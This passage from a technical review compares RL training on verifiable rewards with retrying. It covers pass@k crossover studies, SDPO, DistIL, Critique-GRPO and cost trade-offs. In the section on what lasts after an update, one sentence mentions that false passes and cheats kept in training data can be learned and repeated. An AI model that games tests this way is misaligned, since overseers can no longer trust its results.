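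They also found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of this change is probably chance, because a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. They have better evidence from an experiment in which training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their method scores a failure as −1, so training can make the model less likely to repeat what it wrote even when all eight attempts fail, whereas in GRPO the advantages would all be zero.

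### How real are the crossings?

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examines the evidence that base models overtake trained ones as the number of attempts grows. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Only one of nine public trained models, four of which Yue and colleagues had used, met this requirement, and it no longer did once the test was corrected for the number of models.

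Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the software cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers but only 12.2% of its trained version's. The trained version never fell behind that base model at 8,000 tokens, but it clearly did at 32,000.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems with the higher limit, making 128 attempts at each.

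| Trained model | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Trained model's lead after 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points |

The losses for the two smaller models are statistically solid but much smaller than the gains on the first attempt. The two larger models show no clear loss.

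A small minority of problems caused the losses. Training made hard problems easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, the trained model never succeeded and nearly always gave the same wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Such failures may occur when most of the base model's errors on a problem are the same wrong answer, because training that concentrates probability can favour that answer too.

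In a separate experiment, Yang trained several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version fine-tuned on example answers stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

Smaller studies from late 2026 point in both directions:

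- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.
- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one 19, which led the team to cancel a longer training run. It leaves open whether a different recipe, such as ProRL's longer and more varied training, would have done better. Yang's results for ProRL-1.5B suggest that such a recipe doesn't always prevent the loss.
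- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that coverage rose. OLMo-2-1B went from 58.0% to 61.3% on its first try and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 tries. They still conclude that training only sharpened what the model knew, mainly because the base model could already solve nearly everything.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active at the end, and treats them as new reasoning behaviour. This evidence is suggestive, but new internal features don't show that the model can solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

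Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an ability. In principle, the base model can already write almost any solution. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten, saying that the base model already had the solution is technically correct but not very useful. The evidence suggests that training on verdicts mostly makes solutions already within the base model's reach more likely. It sometimes puts a few of those practically out of reach and sometimes brings new ones within reach. The comparisons by Yue, Chen and Yang used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't settle what much larger training runs do.

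For a retry loop, the number of attempts matters most. All four trained models in Yang's table were still ahead after ten attempts. A team that makes hundreds of attempts per task should test the base model too, with a generous length limit.

### Training on the feedback itself

GRPO uses only the pass-or-fail result, even when the tests also printed what went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues designed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) to train on that output as well. The model acts as its own teacher, because it often makes better predictions when it has seen the feedback.

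The model first writes an attempt from the task alone, and the validator returns its feedback. The software then adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the same model over the existing attempt, without generating any new text. At each position, this gives the probability of every possible next token for a model that knows the feedback. Training moves the model without the feedback towards those probabilities. With x as the task, f as the feedback and y as the attempt, the advantage of token v at position t is

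```
ln [ π(v | x, f, y up to t) / π(v | x, y up to t) ]
```

It is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

This example uses invented probabilities for the median function that omits the even case. After the sorting line, the model writes `return` with probability 0.6 and `if` with probability 0.3. When the prompt includes "median([4,1,3,2]) returned 3, expected 2.5", those probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.8. The advantage of `return` is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and that of `if` is about +1.0, although the model never wrote `if`. The feedback gives no reason to change the sorting line, so the advantages of its tokens are near zero. GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same advantage.

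If another attempt in the group passed, the software shows that attempt to the teacher as a sample solution. So SDPO can also work when the validator returns only verdicts, as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The model's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. The paper doesn't describe a split between training and test problems, so these scores probably measure how well the model learned these problems more than how well it would solve new ones.

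The experiments on science questions and tool use used separate test questions, and the validator returned only verdicts. Across two models and five subjects, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. SDPO's advantage was largest in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, however, GRPO did better with both models.

### Richer feedback or finer credit?

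SDPO uses more feedback than GRPO and also gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these differences, Hübotter and colleagues tested a version that averaged SDPO's advantages over the whole attempt, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still clearly beat GRPO on the programming problems. Scoring one token at each position did better, and scoring the 100 most likely tokens at each position did best. Both the richer feedback and the finer-grained advantages therefore seem to help.

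A second experiment varied what the teacher saw. All scores are for the trained model after 60 steps.

| What the teacher saw besides the task | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A passing attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Test output and a passing attempt | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

SDPO needed both test output and a passing attempt to do well. Test output alone did no better than a passing attempt alone, even though GRPO can't use that kind of feedback. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt made the results worse. Before any training, the teacher wrote programs with the same test output as the failed attempt 30.0% of the time when that attempt was in its prompt, compared with 10.1% when it wasn't. Training would build this copying, which also occurs in revision loops, into the model's weights.

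Weak models gain less from SDPO because they are worse at using feedback. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, and it was worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt stronger models.

The teacher also has to change slowly or not at all. When it was the latest version of the model, training eventually broke down and the best score was 36.1%. The score reached 48.8% with a fixed teacher and 49.3% with one that gradually followed the model.

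### A three-way test on single questions

Hübotter and colleagues also compared resampling, revision and weight updates. They gave Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off, one hard programming question at a time and counted the attempts until one passed. The revision prompt contained feedback from earlier attempts but not the attempts themselves, because including them gave worse results. When the prompt reached 32,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest feedback. SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts. They ran each of these two methods five times per question.

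The table gives the share of cases in which each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts. Nine of the 19 questions are very hard, with less than a 3% chance of a pass in 64 fresh attempts.

| Method | Nine very hard questions | All 19 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Revision | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| Weight updates (SDPO) | 53.2% | 78% |

SDPO could learn before its first success, which GRPO can't do. It also solved one question that no other method solved, taking 321 attempts in its fastest run. Showing the model its feedback once was not enough, since the teacher at the start of training had a measured success rate of zero on 15 of the 19 questions.

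But these percentages are much less certain than they look. The resampling figures come from 2,944 attempts per question, and with that many, the 3% cutoff allows at most one pass. Four questions with one pass each and five with none would give exactly 41.5%, so one more or one fewer lucky attempt would have changed that figure by about ten points. The same attempts probably also determined which questions counted as very hard. If so, the comparison is biased against resampling, because some questions were included only because resampling had bad luck on them. The experimenters also kept only questions that at least one method solved, which raises all three percentages.

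The average saving was modest too. On the very hard questions, SDPO took 1,739 attempts on average, counting unsuccessful runs as 2,750, and resampling took 2,180. Resampling was faster on 8 of the 19 questions. These comparisons leave out the computation for SDPO's updates. Because the test used a single 8-billion-parameter model and so few questions, it shows that updating the weights can beat both kinds of retry on a pass-or-fail task, but not that it usually does.

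### Other ways to train on feedback

An SDPO update can make a model worse even when its teacher is better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with a choice between three answers, which score 1, 0.5 and 0. The table works through a similar invented case.

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average score |
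|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Model with feedback (teacher) | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
| After a small SDPO step | 8.4% | 63.7% | 28.0% | 0.402 |
| After a small DistIL step | 10.5% | 67.6% | 21.9% | 0.443 |

An idealised SDPO step multiplies the model's probability for each answer by a power, here 0.1, of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the step takes a lot of probability away from it, and much of that goes to the bad answer. DistIL, the method Agrawal and colleagues propose, moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's. Such a small step raises the model's average score whenever the teacher's average is higher than the model's.

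DistIL adapts DAgger, an older method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what the learner should have done in each situation it reached. DistIL also assigns credit to early tokens differently from SDPO, which scores a token only by the teacher's disagreement at that position. If an early choice looks harmless but leads to trouble later, DistIL counts the later disagreement against that choice.

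On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. DistIL's lead over SDPO is small, and Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8% for SDPO with somewhat different sampling settings. DistIL's advantage was clearer on science questions, where it averaged about three points more than SDPO after five hours of training for both models tested.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on 738 mathematics problems, chosen because a 4-billion-parameter model had failed each of them 512 times. GRPO did not change the models' benchmark scores, as expected when every attempt fails. DistIL improved the scores, but it had the correct solutions as feedback, which GRPO could not use.

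Zhang and colleagues' Critique-GRPO adds revision to GRPO. When every attempt at a question fails, the model receives a critique of each attempt and writes a revision. The method then adds some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, to the group. With eight failures and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. The model can then learn to write the corrected answer without the critique, whereas it would have learned nothing from the eight failures alone.

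Detailed critiques made revisions much more likely to succeed. Even after ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Telling it only that its answer was incorrect led to a successful revision on 7.1% of those questions, though some of these successes may have come from the extra tries. Also giving it the correct final answer didn't help (6.9%), but step-by-step critiques, mainly from GPT-4o, raised the figure to 55.4%.

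After training, though, the kind of critique mattered much less. The model averaged 47.1% on the eight benchmarks when trained with step-by-step critiques and 44.6% when told only that the answer was incorrect, compared with 42.7% for the better of two GRPO versions. Of the 4.4-point gain over GRPO, 3.1 points came from giving more weight to revision tokens to which the model had assigned low probability. Adding revisions with critiques contributed only 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions another 0.7. A critique can therefore make a model much better at fixing its answers, while training on the revisions improves its unaided answers less.

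### What lasts after an update

Unlike a retry, a parameter update still affects the model's answers once the attempts and feedback are no longer in the prompt, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. Hübotter and colleagues tested their programming models on following instructions, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The average score was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO, 41.8% after GRPO and 41.4% after fine-tuning on the teacher's own correct programs. These losses are small, but a retry loop doesn't cause them at all. If false passes and cheats stay in the training data, the model can also learn to repeat them.

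The weights don't keep a readable record of which test failed or what the model changed in response, so a team that needs this information should save its logs. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Deleting a conversation removes a bad revision completely, but undoing a bad update usually means restoring an earlier copy of the weights and losing any useful training that came after it.

Training saves money if enough similar tasks will follow. Suppose it costs as much as 100,000 attempts and raises the chance of a pass from 0.2 to 0.4. The mean number of attempts per task falls from 5 to 2.5, so the training pays for itself after 40,000 tasks. For a few hundred tasks, retrying would be much cheaper.
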